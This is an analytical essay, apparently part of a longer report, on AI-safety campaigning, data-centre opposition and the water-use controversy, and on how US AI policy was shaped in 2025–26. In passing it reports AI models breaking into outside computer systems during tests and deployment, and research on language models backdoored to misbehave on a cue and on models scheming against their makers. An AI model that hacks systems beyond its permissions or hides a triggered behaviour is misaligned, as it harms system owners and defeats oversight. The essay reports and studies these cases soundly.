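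One video is a small experiment with no control group, and YouTube might have promoted it for some other reason. Even so, it shows the pressure on campaigners more directly than the studies of moral and emotional words on Twitter do. The maker changed one word in the title while the underlying research stayed the same, and he would have chosen his next title knowing that the more frightening word had worked better.

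### What warnings do to people's other worries

Critics of the campaign have often argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

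Three preregistered survey experiments included a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

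This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It also suggests that extinction warnings persuade people to some extent, although Harrison had advised AI protesters to talk about injustice instead of probabilities. But participants read only a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could still displace other subjects there even if ordinary people can worry about both.

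In 2026 Transformer reported that Social Change Lab, which studies protest, had found autonomous weapons to be the subject most likely to make people see AI as a threat. A halt to more capable systems would do little to stop these weapons, because armies can build them with existing models. If campaigners used this finding to recruit people through fear of autonomous weapons and then asked for a pause, their demand would not match their claim, which was also the problem with the campaign against GM crops.

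None of this work measured whether people came away with an accurate idea of the danger. A message could raise concern by helping someone understand a real risk or by making a small risk seem certain, and asking how worried they are would not distinguish the two.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer reported that officers had found a manifesto listing other AI executives' names and home addresses, and that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that posts on a Substack account in his name had also discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

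PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and rejected all violence and intimidation. Others in AI safety also condemned the attack. Some industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Many strangers on Reddit and Instagram praised the attacker.

Anyone could join the Discord server, and 34 messages do not show that PauseAI encouraged the suspect. It is harder to tell whether the message itself makes violence more likely. A young man who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may see attacking one of them as self-defence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an enforced ban, and an attack on one executive would not stop the other companies or bring a treaty closer. But someone who has taken in only the title of their book has the frightening premise without the reasons to choose a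 peaceful remedy.

Transformer pointed out that decades of frightening climate messages have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is useful, but climate campaigners have rarely said that decisions at a handful of named companies will kill everyone within a few years. One alleged attacker is also far too little evidence to estimate the effect of a message that millions have heard.

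Before the attack, in November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to someone formerly associated with Stop AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had also hired the campaigner John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips spread of a podcast in which he said that people should respond to the AI race by walking to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

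The Center had linked itself to Sherman by hiring him, and it probably limited the damage by breaking with him so quickly. But the episode supports Leicht's fear that outsiders will associate experts with the most extreme thing an activist says.

There is less evidence that either episode shut experts out. In September 2026, five months after the attack, Louise Haigh, Britain's first secretary of state, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI development. She spoke on the day PauseAI protested outside Downing Street, as Foot reported, and she cited the developers. One minister's speech cannot settle the matter, and nobody seems to have surveyed officials' trust in safety researchers before and after the attack.

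### Has the research got better or worse?

No published study appears to measure how the quality of technical safety research has changed since 2023, or how much campaigning contributed to any change. A serious study would need independent judges to grade papers from before and after 2023 without knowing their dates. It would also need to separate the campaign's effect from the effects of new models, new funding and a large increase in the number of researchers.

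The field runs more experiments than it used to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when given a particular cue, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Such work partly answers the old complaint that nobody had tried to test the field's arguments. Experiments probably increased mainly because models became capable enough to experiment on, which would have happened without any protests.

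More experiments do not guarantee better reasoning. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised studies of whether AI systems scheme against their makers. They compared these studies to 1970s research that claimed to have taught apes human language. In both fields, they wrote, researchers relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and described behaviour in terms that assumed human-like intentions. Those faults would make a result more useful to a campaigner, but researchers who expect to find scheming could make all of these mistakes without any public pressure.

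Some researchers have also published results that were awkward for the campaign. In July 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools. That December the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* had helped convince many people that superintelligence was near, released a new model that put the full automation of programming roughly three years later than its previous model had. AI has improved a great deal since then. Still, it is a good sign that both groups, like Hausfather and Peters in climate science, published their findings when a more alarming story would have been useful.

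A change in the other direction is harder to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests, and attributed this more to operational mistakes than to alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness, as Hall described. It published this second account the week Coxon resigned. An outsider can't tell from the timing whether public alarm made the company more willing to blame its models, or whether its researchers had looked more closely at what the models had done.

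Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and leads the AI Futures Project, worries more about the influence of AI companies than about pressure from crowds. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies badly.

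## Opposition to data centres and the claims about water

Marches against superintelligence have drawn about a thousand people at most. The movement against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, is far larger. On 3 November 2026 it won 40 of 41 local votes across ten American states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the voters' worries as water and electricity demand, land, noise and strain on local utilities. The most famous claim about water was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

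### Polls and ballots

The share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28 per cent in January 2026 to half by October, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Other surveys used looser wording and found more opposition. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48 per cent of all Americans were strongly opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure that November. Few people claim to know the subject well, according to CBS News's *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

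Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, sorted the November results by type:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres, or most or large ones | 17 | Approved |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Require zoning, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
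| Rezone land or otherwise help a project along | 6 | Rejected |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only the last result, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the movement. These results somewhat overstate national opposition, because places tend to hold such votes where a project is already in dispute. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and nine of the measures only recorded an opinion. Still, 20 places adopted a ban or a moratorium, and no campaign over extinction risk has won anything comparable.

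The issue also reached larger elections. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*, reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, after data centres' effect on bills became a central issue. Ruddock opposes data centres but concedes that statewide victories rarely depend on one subject.

### What New York has actually paused

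New York's moratorium is the movement's best-known victory, but it is narrower than the word suggests. Both houses of the state legislature passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June 2026. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 44 to 16 and 102 to 39. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but issued her own executive order on 14 July.

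Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Projects that need only local permits can go ahead, as can those whose applications the agency had marked complete before that date. Data centres mainly for medicine, education, manufacturing or some kinds of research are exempt. The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline.

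The legislature's bill would cover data centres of 20 megawatts or more and require them to produce their own power, some of it renewable. Lawmakers and campaigners were still rallying for the governor's signature on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). So New York's statewide moratorium, though in force, rests on an order that a governor can withdraw, not on a statute.

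Hochul's change of mind is good evidence of the movement's leverage. In May she ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". Two months later she announced one, and by October it was central to her re-election campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). Voters supported it by two to one, though only 2 per cent called data centres their most important issue. An issue apparently doesn't have to come first with voters to move a governor, at least when it also affects the cost of living. Hochul herself said that the size of the 30 pending applications had helped persuade her.

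The movement does not always win at state level. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, and MultiState, which tracks legislation, says opponents then turned to local ballot measures.

### A wrong unit in Chile

In her 2025 bestseller *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago. She wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population.

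She started from Google's filing with the Chilean government, which gave a figure of 169 litres of drinking water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. In response to a freedom of information request, the local water agency put residential use in Cerrillos at 5,097,946.72 in 2019. The agency labelled this figure as litres, the unit the request had asked for. Google's annual figure is 1,045 times the residential one.

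The agency had in fact supplied the figure for residents' water use in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Residents therefore used about 5.1 billion litres. This lowers the ratio to 1.045, meaning that the data centre, at its maximum, would have used about 4.5 per cent more water than residents did.

Andy Masley caught the mistake in November 2025. WIRED (2025) describes him as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, and effective altruist circles supply much of AI safety's money and staff. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), he divided the printed figure by the population and the number of days in a year. This gave about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water to cover drinking, cooking and washing. With the correct unit, the result is about 159 litres.

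Hao had been suspicious too. She told Masley that her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency about the units and received no reply, and that journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute then corroborated the number. They presumably knew the story well, but the unit still needed checking. After Masley raised the matter, the collaborator went back and confirmed the error. Hao (2025) published the correction on 17 December with the full calculation, and took responsibility for not testing the figure against common sense.

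Hao also corrected a sentence about global water use, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Her source, a paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and two colleagues, gave that range for withdrawal, meaning all the water that data centres and their power stations take from rivers, lakes and pipes, most of which is returned. The paper's next sentence put consumption, the water that evaporates, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9 per cent of the 4.2 to 6.6 billion withdrawn. The researchers had made the distinction clear, but it was lost when their work reached a popular audience.

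### Maximum use and likely use

Masley also objected that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and that companies apply for enough to cover the hottest day with every server running. Hao did not accept this objection. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for about the same amount and used roughly a fifth of it. Masley guessed from this that the Chilean site would need about 3.8 million litres a day. He called this 3 per cent of the supply from the wider water system, which serves about 650,000 people, but he made a mistake when multiplying by 365, and his daily figure gives 2.6 per cent.

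Hao replied that scientists have not agreed on what discount to apply, so any choice would be speculation, and that she had written "could use". She also pointed out that a permit does not always set a final limit on water use. Amazon asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to let three existing data centres use 48 per cent more water, citing hotter weather.

Both have a point. Masley's estimate is probably closer to what the building would have used in an ordinary year. But a water utility must be able to meet peak demand, which comes in hot weather, when supply is most likely to be short. The fairest sentence would have given both numbers.

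### The bottle of water

The other famous estimate also comes from Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. In April 2023, he and his colleagues estimated that ChatGPT uses 500 millilitres of water for every 20 to 50 questions it answers.

The researchers based their estimate on OpenAI's statement that GPT-3, its 2020 model, used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, and they assumed 0.004 kilowatt-hours for one response. Cooling an average American data centre evaporates about 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, or 2.2 millilitres per response. Generating the electricity evaporates another 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour. Because the building needs about 17 per cent more power than the servers alone, generation adds 14.7 millilitres per response. The total is 16.9 millilitres, so a bottle covers about 30 responses. Nearly nine-tenths of that water evaporates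 at power stations rather than at the data centre.

Ren's team later revised the range to 10 to 50 medium-length responses, which did not lower the estimate. The team also made clear that the range applied to GPT-3, an old model. In 2024 *The Washington Post*, working with Ren's group, estimated that the newer GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a single 100-word email. This assumed 140 watt-hours of electricity, 35 times the figure for GPT-3.

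That now looks far too high for ordinary use. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water. Ren rightly objected that Google had left out the water used by power stations. At the rate in his own paper, that adds about 0.75 millilitres, so a typical prompt uses about one millilitre and a bottle is enough for roughly 500 prompts. Google chose what to measure, and a long task for an AI agent can use as much water as a great many prompts. But someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day does not use a noticeable amount of water. Masley told the Carnegie Endowment's podcast that he knew of no major researcher who thought otherwise (Bateman and Masley, 2026).

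### Small national share, large local ones

Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity. Most of these data centres were not running AI. Their use was a little under 0.2 per cent of the roughly 132 billion gallons the United States consumed each day. Figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory imply a share of about 0.5 per cent because they include water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Masley thinks this holds data centres responsible for evaporation that rainfall partly replaces.

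Data centres can account for a small share of water use even in the desert. Masley cites an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025. The county uses about 777 billion gallons a year, so the data centres' share would be 0.12 per cent. Golf courses there use about 30 times as much as the data centres.

But national averages don't show how much water data centres use locally. Microsoft's data centres in Iowa took 6 per cent of their district's water in one month of 2022, while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there and the state was in its second year of drought. The Dalles is a harder case for Masley, because although Google may have used only a fifth of its permit, that came to more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that most of the state's data centres used no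 more water than a large office building, but a few used much more.

Masley wrote that he had not found one place in America where a data centre's normal operation had harmed access to water. If he is right, opponents have mostly been objecting to a risk, which can still be reasonable where a town has little water to spare. "Normal operation" also leaves out leaks, construction and poor metering. Ars Technica's *Data center guzzled 30 million gallons of water and nobody noticed for months* (2026) reports a case of poor metering.

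Secrecy makes the claims about water harder to judge. City officials in The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use figures from a newspaper, but later released them. In Uruguay, the environment ministry withheld the figures for a proposed Google data centre, calling them proprietary, until a researcher named Daniel Pena sued and won in March 2023. The plan called for two million gallons of drinking water a day, about 1.5 per cent of the supply for greater Montevideo. Thousands of people protested during a severe drought. Google later switched to a cooling system that used no water and cut the project to a third of its size.

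Companies and officials share some of the blame for bad estimates, because people who cannot get the real number will use whatever number they have. Campaigners also improved the evidence in the Uruguayan case, where the figure became public only because one of them went to court. Cooling without water usually takes more electricity, so it can reduce demand on the town's water supply but increase demand on its power supply.

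### Bills, fumes, noise and tax breaks

The complaint about electricity is stronger. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, which by Masley's count is more than 20 times their share of water use. Grid operators also have to plan for new data centres years ahead. By May 2026, New York's grid operator had requests from data centres for nearly 12 gigawatts in its queue, although companies often ask to connect more projects than they build.

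The best evidence on bills comes from PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres were responsible for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction, which customers pay through their bills. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley found that in states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024, average prices tended to rise less, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the network. Data centres can therefore lower bills where a grid has spare capacity, but they can raise them where capacity is short, as it was on several large grids by 2026.

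How much a data centre pollutes the air depends on the site. The clearest case is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines to power its data centre for about a year before the county granted a permit. The site is near mostly black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry, and how much the turbines worsened the air is still in dispute. A data centre that uses ordinary grid power and occasionally tests its diesel generators causes much less local air pollution. Capital B, a news organisation for black communities, linked the November results to pollution and utility costs in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

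Noise from fans and generators affects few people, but they can hear it and measure it themselves. Tax breaks are mostly on the public record. Ruddock cites a projection by Good Jobs First, a group that criticises business subsidies, that the Texas sales-tax exemption will cost about $3.3 billion. Such totals assume that the companies would have built in Texas anyway. Data centres also pay substantial local property tax, though they employ few people once construction ends.

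### Did the campaign need the weak claim?

The movement could probably have won many of these votes by campaigning on electricity bills alone, though nobody has tested how the votes would have gone if campaigners had never mentioned water. The laws offer indirect evidence. New York's order and its rival bill both define a large data centre by its megawatts, as did the partial bans in four Ohio towns. Grove City, Ohio, set a water threshold of 500,000 gallons a day, but it also set limits on power and land. Fox Business, in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), names electricity costs, land use and local control as the voters' concerns and does not lead with water.

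Water may still have helped to recruit people, since it is easy to picture and everyone needs it. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of public comments at hundreds of local meetings were negative, with water and power the main concerns. The percentage means little because people mostly attend such meetings to object, but water was still a main concern almost a year after Hao's correction.

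The correction changed the book but seems to have had little effect on the campaign. In June 2026 the coalition NY Renews (2026) welcomed the New York bill with a list of harms that began with "huge amounts of fresh water". *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that Hochul also named water, after utility bills and before noise, when she signed her order. Neither the coalition nor Hochul repeated the false comparison. "Huge amounts" is too vague to be false, which also makes it hard to correct. Opposition in POLITICO's poll nearly doubled in the ten months after Hao published her correction.

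This case shows a weak public claim more than damaged research. Ren's paper already distinguished water withdrawal from consumption, and the worst error began in a government office. People near AI safety also deserve credit because one of them corrected the exaggeration. It hurt AI companies, so anyone who hoped to slow those companies down had a reason to leave it alone.

### Whether safety advocates should join

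The laws campaigners have won so far do little about the dangers that AI safety researchers study. They limit where companies build, not what their models can do or how carefully anyone tests them. A developer that loses a vote in Ohio can try another county, state or country, and one in New York can design a site to draw 49 megawatts. Companies can also keep training new models in existing data centres. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and progress might slow, but a company short of it could reduce its service to customers before it cut back on training.

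In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned about loss of human control over AI as well as lost jobs, called for a national moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would leave other countries free to build, and it would only delay construction unless it included a condition about safety.

Some safety campaigners have joined opponents of data centres, at least for a day, as on PauseAI's London march in February. The main argument for the broad coalition that Social Change Lab wants is that it would include more people, and Hochul's reversal suggests that politicians respond faster to such a coalition than to briefings. People who come to a meeting about a local issue, such as a substation, may also stay to hear about superintelligence.

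Others want to keep their distance from the opposition to data centres. Minh Nguyen used water as his example when he warned about poorly informed newcomers. Safety researchers who repeated the thousandfold claim about water would have lost credibility with the officials they need to persuade. Leicht's prediction of capture also applies, because safety researchers and opponents of data centres want different things from a bargain.

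Such a bargain could resemble the terms proposed in New York. Hochul wants data centres to bring their own power or pay extra for it, and her administration suggests that each should give its host community $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the legislature's bill. A resident who feared higher bills could reasonably accept those terms, but someone who feared superintelligence would gain only a delay of about a year.

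Payments may not end residents' opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. If people object to the industry itself and not only to its costs, they would be more useful allies for a campaign to stop superintelligence. They would also be harder to satisfy with a safety law that let construction continue, which many AI safety researchers would accept.

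## Which pressures moved AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Opponents of data centres changed local laws by organising voters, but the main American decisions about the safety of advanced AI models mostly had other causes. The public clearly played a part in one of them, the Senate's July 2025 vote to leave states free to regulate AI. In that debate, campaigners talked mainly about children, artists and the power of technology companies.

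### How the ban on state AI laws failed

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the ban to federal grants for broadband and AI. The change backfired, according to Axios (2025). The bill set aside $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband programme.

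The opponents soon included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Unions, religious groups and more than 100 organisations representing consumers and children joined them. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". Davis said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

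Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and musicians. Campaigners replied that a loophole would still undo Tennessee's protections. She abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Cruz voted for removal too, so the margin mostly shows that senators knew he had lost. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports his claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, which would mean that the near-unanimous vote depended on one senator's change of mind.

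Blackburn said her reason was that states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to. Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest of any member of Congress to the worries of AI safety researchers when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the ban, thought hostility to large technology companies had decided the outcome.

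The most likely cause is therefore pressure from organised groups, combined with state officials' interest in keeping their own powers. Bannon's audience was part of a mass mobilization, though nobody has published a count of the calls. Leicht notes that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's. Activists and pressure groups plainly organised much of the opposition, although Leicht describes it as organic. Cruz blamed "outside interests", but the charge that the opposition was manufactured had no effect, probably because its best-known organisers had no obvious connection to AI safety donors.

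The campaigners' task was also technically easy, because they wanted to stop a bill and never had to agree on what a good AI law would contain.

### California, then New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. They reported in June 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the vetoed bill, then changed his new bill to match their recommendations more closely. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, that September. It is less strict than the one he vetoed, but it requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

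*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) gives the experts' report and Washington's failure to act as the reasons for the law. But companies also influenced what the law could contain. A statement from Wiener's office, published by the California State Senate, said the bill would write companies' existing voluntary promises into law. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (Axios, 2025). SB 53 is probably the best recent result of the inside game in the United States, and it requires little that the leading companies had not already promised.

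The campaign against the federal ban on state AI laws also helped California pass its AI law. If the ban had survived, California might have had to choose between that law and federal money. The campaigners were mostly defending children, musicians and states' rights, but they preserved the option of state legislation, which the experts then used.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign it only if legislators replaced almost all of it with California's wording. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators recovered a requirement for companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only have good reason to believe that one occurred. New York also gets a new office to oversee AI. But the sponsors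 lost a rule that would have kept companies from releasing unsafe models. They also lost a test based on the cost of computing, which would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

Hochul said she signed the law because the federal government would not protect people, but that doesn't explain why she weakened it. The reason was probably industry lobbying, since the bill's sponsors said technology firms had spent millions opposing it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Seven months later she gave voters a pause on data-centre permits that she had previously ruled out. This suggests that voters can win more from a governor than experts can, although data centres also affect electricity bills and she was by then running for re-election.

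### Political money and who pays for safety

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds that supports candidates who favour rapid AI development and opposes those who don't. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer reported that the network had more than $100 million at launch, but later reported that it had raised more than $75 million. The first figure may have included pledges.

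One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress, IAPP reported. Attacking one sponsor can also warn other legislators, but only if those legislators think the money might lose them votes. The industry's spending is therefore some evidence for PauseAI's view that elections matter to AI policy, since people who expected experts and officials to settle everything in private would have less reason to pay for campaigns.

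Opponents of AI safety say rich donors are behind its apparent public support. The charge has some basis, since a few donors have paid for much of the field's work. But the industry's campaign also depends on a small number of wealthy people. The American Edge Project, which Meta backs, was one of the groups that complained on behalf of "American innovation" when the Senate removed the ban. Knowing who paid for a campaign doesn't help anyone judge whether advanced AI is dangerous.

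### A hacking model and an order that lost its force

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Mythos, an unreleased model, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The White House then drafted an executive order that would let developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing before release. The testing could last 90 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to object. Sacks told him that some people in the industry feared voluntary testing would become compulsory in practice. Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's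 lead over China.

Days earlier, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, but they did not get it. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, after officials had cut the testing period to 30 days and Sacks had dropped his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

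Mythos seems to explain why the order was issued, and company interests explain most of its terms. A letter from 60 political figures is not a mass movement, so its failure is only weak evidence about what a mass movement could have done.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of the same technology with more safeguards, for general use. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban would have covered some of Anthropic's employees, so the company withdrew both models from everyone. Officials said they feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently helped trigger the ban. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so a wish to hurt a rival is not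 an obvious explanation.

The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities its future models to test before release. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it more widely only after officials agreed. In August the administration finished its rules for voluntary testing but kept them secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse to take part after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

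This was the toughest action against an AI model in these two years, and it did not require a popular campaign. Such power can also be unreliable, because officials used it in response to a security concern and a private call, and they could withdraw it just as easily. The action did not commit them to preventing the loss of control that many AI safety researchers fear.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

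On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

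According to the letter, AI might soon do most AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, but the letter included no request to slow down yet. It also said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Protesters in San Francisco had made a similar point that month when they asked companies to promise a pause if all the others did. But Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, so the similarity is poor evidence that the protesters influenced the letter.

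The break-in probably helped the letter attract signatures and attention, but the letter did not mention it. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a message from the companies' leaders, although 1,171 people chose to sign it. Many of them had direct knowledge of the systems and some financial reason to stay quiet.

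On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Vice-President Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

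Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Those failures prompted the accord, which relied on self-regulation because both the companies and the White House preferred it. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and it led to some further commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

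On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave those warnings had all the advantages that insider advocacy is supposed to provide, including expertise and access to the people in charge.

### What the company leaders proposed in November

Amodei went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

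Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic, and one company's delay does not stop the others.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. *The Next Web* reported that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. The proposal is therefore some way from an enforceable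 rule. It is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's support for Leading the Future.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. An earlier bill gives that suspicion some support. In October *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. After they objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

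The leaders most likely made these proposals because of what they had seen their own systems do and because they wanted to influence rules that now looked possible. Self-interest does not explain everything they proposed, since government power to stop training could hurt Anthropic as much as its rivals.

### Was a movement unnecessary?

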